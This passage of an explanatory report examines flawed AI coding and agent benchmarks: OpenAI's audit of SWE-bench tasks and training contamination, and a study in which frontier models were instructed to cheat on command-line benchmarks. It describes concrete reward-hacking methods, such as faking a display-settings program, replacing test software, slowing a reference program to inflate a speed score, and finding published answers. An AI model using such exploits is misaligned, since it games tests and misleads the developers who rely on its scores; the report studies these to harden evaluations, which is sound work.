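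OpenAI looked at 138 of the 500 tasks, choosing ones that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious problems in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

- In 35.5% of the sample, the tests insisted on details of the solution that the issue didn't require.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the issue didn't mention.
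- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

In one task, the tests required a function name that wasn't in the issue. Flaws like this make an honest model's score too low. The sample was also far from typical, because OpenAI had chosen tasks that a strong model kept failing. The 82 tasks are about 16% of the benchmark, and the audit doesn't show how many of the others have the same problems.

OpenAI's second reason was that models had been trained on the answers. Given a few hints, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of the developers' fixes or of the task descriptions. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a setting that the issue didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from the project's release notes.

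This is ordinary contamination, which inflates scores. So the two problems that led OpenAI to abandon the benchmark push scores in opposite directions, and neither is the flaw the Berkeley team exploited.

In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI withdrew the advice to use SWE-bench Pro instead, after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July 2026.

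This later audit did find some tests that checked too little of the requested feature, so an unfinished fix could get full marks. OpenAI's automated review put 4.1% of the benchmark in this group, and the engineers who reviewed the tasks put it at 9.4%. Passing these tests with incomplete work is another way a model can score too high without reward hacking.

### What models can find when told to cheat

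Audits of normal runs can only find cheating that models do without being told to. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) instead told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to cheat on 1,968 tasks from five command-line benchmarks, and counted how often they succeeded. The models could see the task description and work in the task's environment, but they couldn't read the scorer's code.

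The models found a way to cheat on 323 tasks, or 16%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, they found one for 13 of 89 tasks, or 15%. In a quarter of cases, the model had solved the task properly despite being told not to, and a language-model judge removed those passes. The researchers manually checked the first 49 tasks with a confirmed exploit and found no mistakes.

One task asked for a virtual display that supported three screen resolutions. Some agents replaced the program that reports the display's settings with a fake that listed all three. The Berkeley exploit for Terminal-Bench also used a fake program, but that one replaced the testing software, so it worked on every task, while the fake display program was useful for only one.

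That difference explains much of the gap between 16% and the near-perfect hack rates in the May paper. BenchJack's auditor could find flaws in the shared harness by reading its code, while the models in this study worked on one task at a time and had to guess what the scorer would check.

Zhong and colleagues give an example of how much access to the scorer's code helps. KernelBench tests whether a model can write fast programs for graphics chips. On one of its tasks, the scorer compared the speed of the agent's program with that of a reference program, so an agent could raise its score by slowing down the reference. Agents that could read the scorer's code did this twice. None did in 49 attempts without the code, although they could in principle have worked out the idea from the task.

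A model could exceed the 16%. In a separate experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 39% of its attacks on a set of 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, again without seeing the scorer's code. The rate can vary widely with the model, the tasks and the number of attempts. A later model may also find a flaw in a task on which every tested model failed to cheat.

The 16% is also not an estimate of cheating in normal use, because the models were following an instruction. It fits the concern Wang and colleagues raise about their own exploits. Even when three strong models tried to cheat, they found no way to do so on 76 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0.

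### The five benchmarks without comparable evidence

None of these audits covers WebArena, FieldWorkArena, CAR-bench, GAIA or OSWorld. Dong and colleagues reviewed WebArena and OSWorld trajectories, but only failures, so their review can't show how models got their scores.

The results for SWE-bench Pro suggest checking GAIA first, because it has the most similar weakness. An agent could come across GAIA's published answers just as Opus 4.8 came across published fixes. The closest evidence comes from Tencent's internal web-research benchmark, where Shao and colleagues found supported problems in only 3 of 300 trajectories. That benchmark has different questions, so the low rate may not apply to GAIA.

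On WebArena, an agent could have opened the stored answers in its browser, but it would first have had to discover that they were there. An OSWorld agent might produce a file with only the features the script checks, and someone reading the trajectory would have to decide whether it had cheated or just done the task badly. On CAR-bench, an agent is less likely to inflate its score by looking up a published solution than by giving up on every request or misleading the judge. For FieldWorkArena, a reader would first need to know which of the two scoring methods produced a published score.
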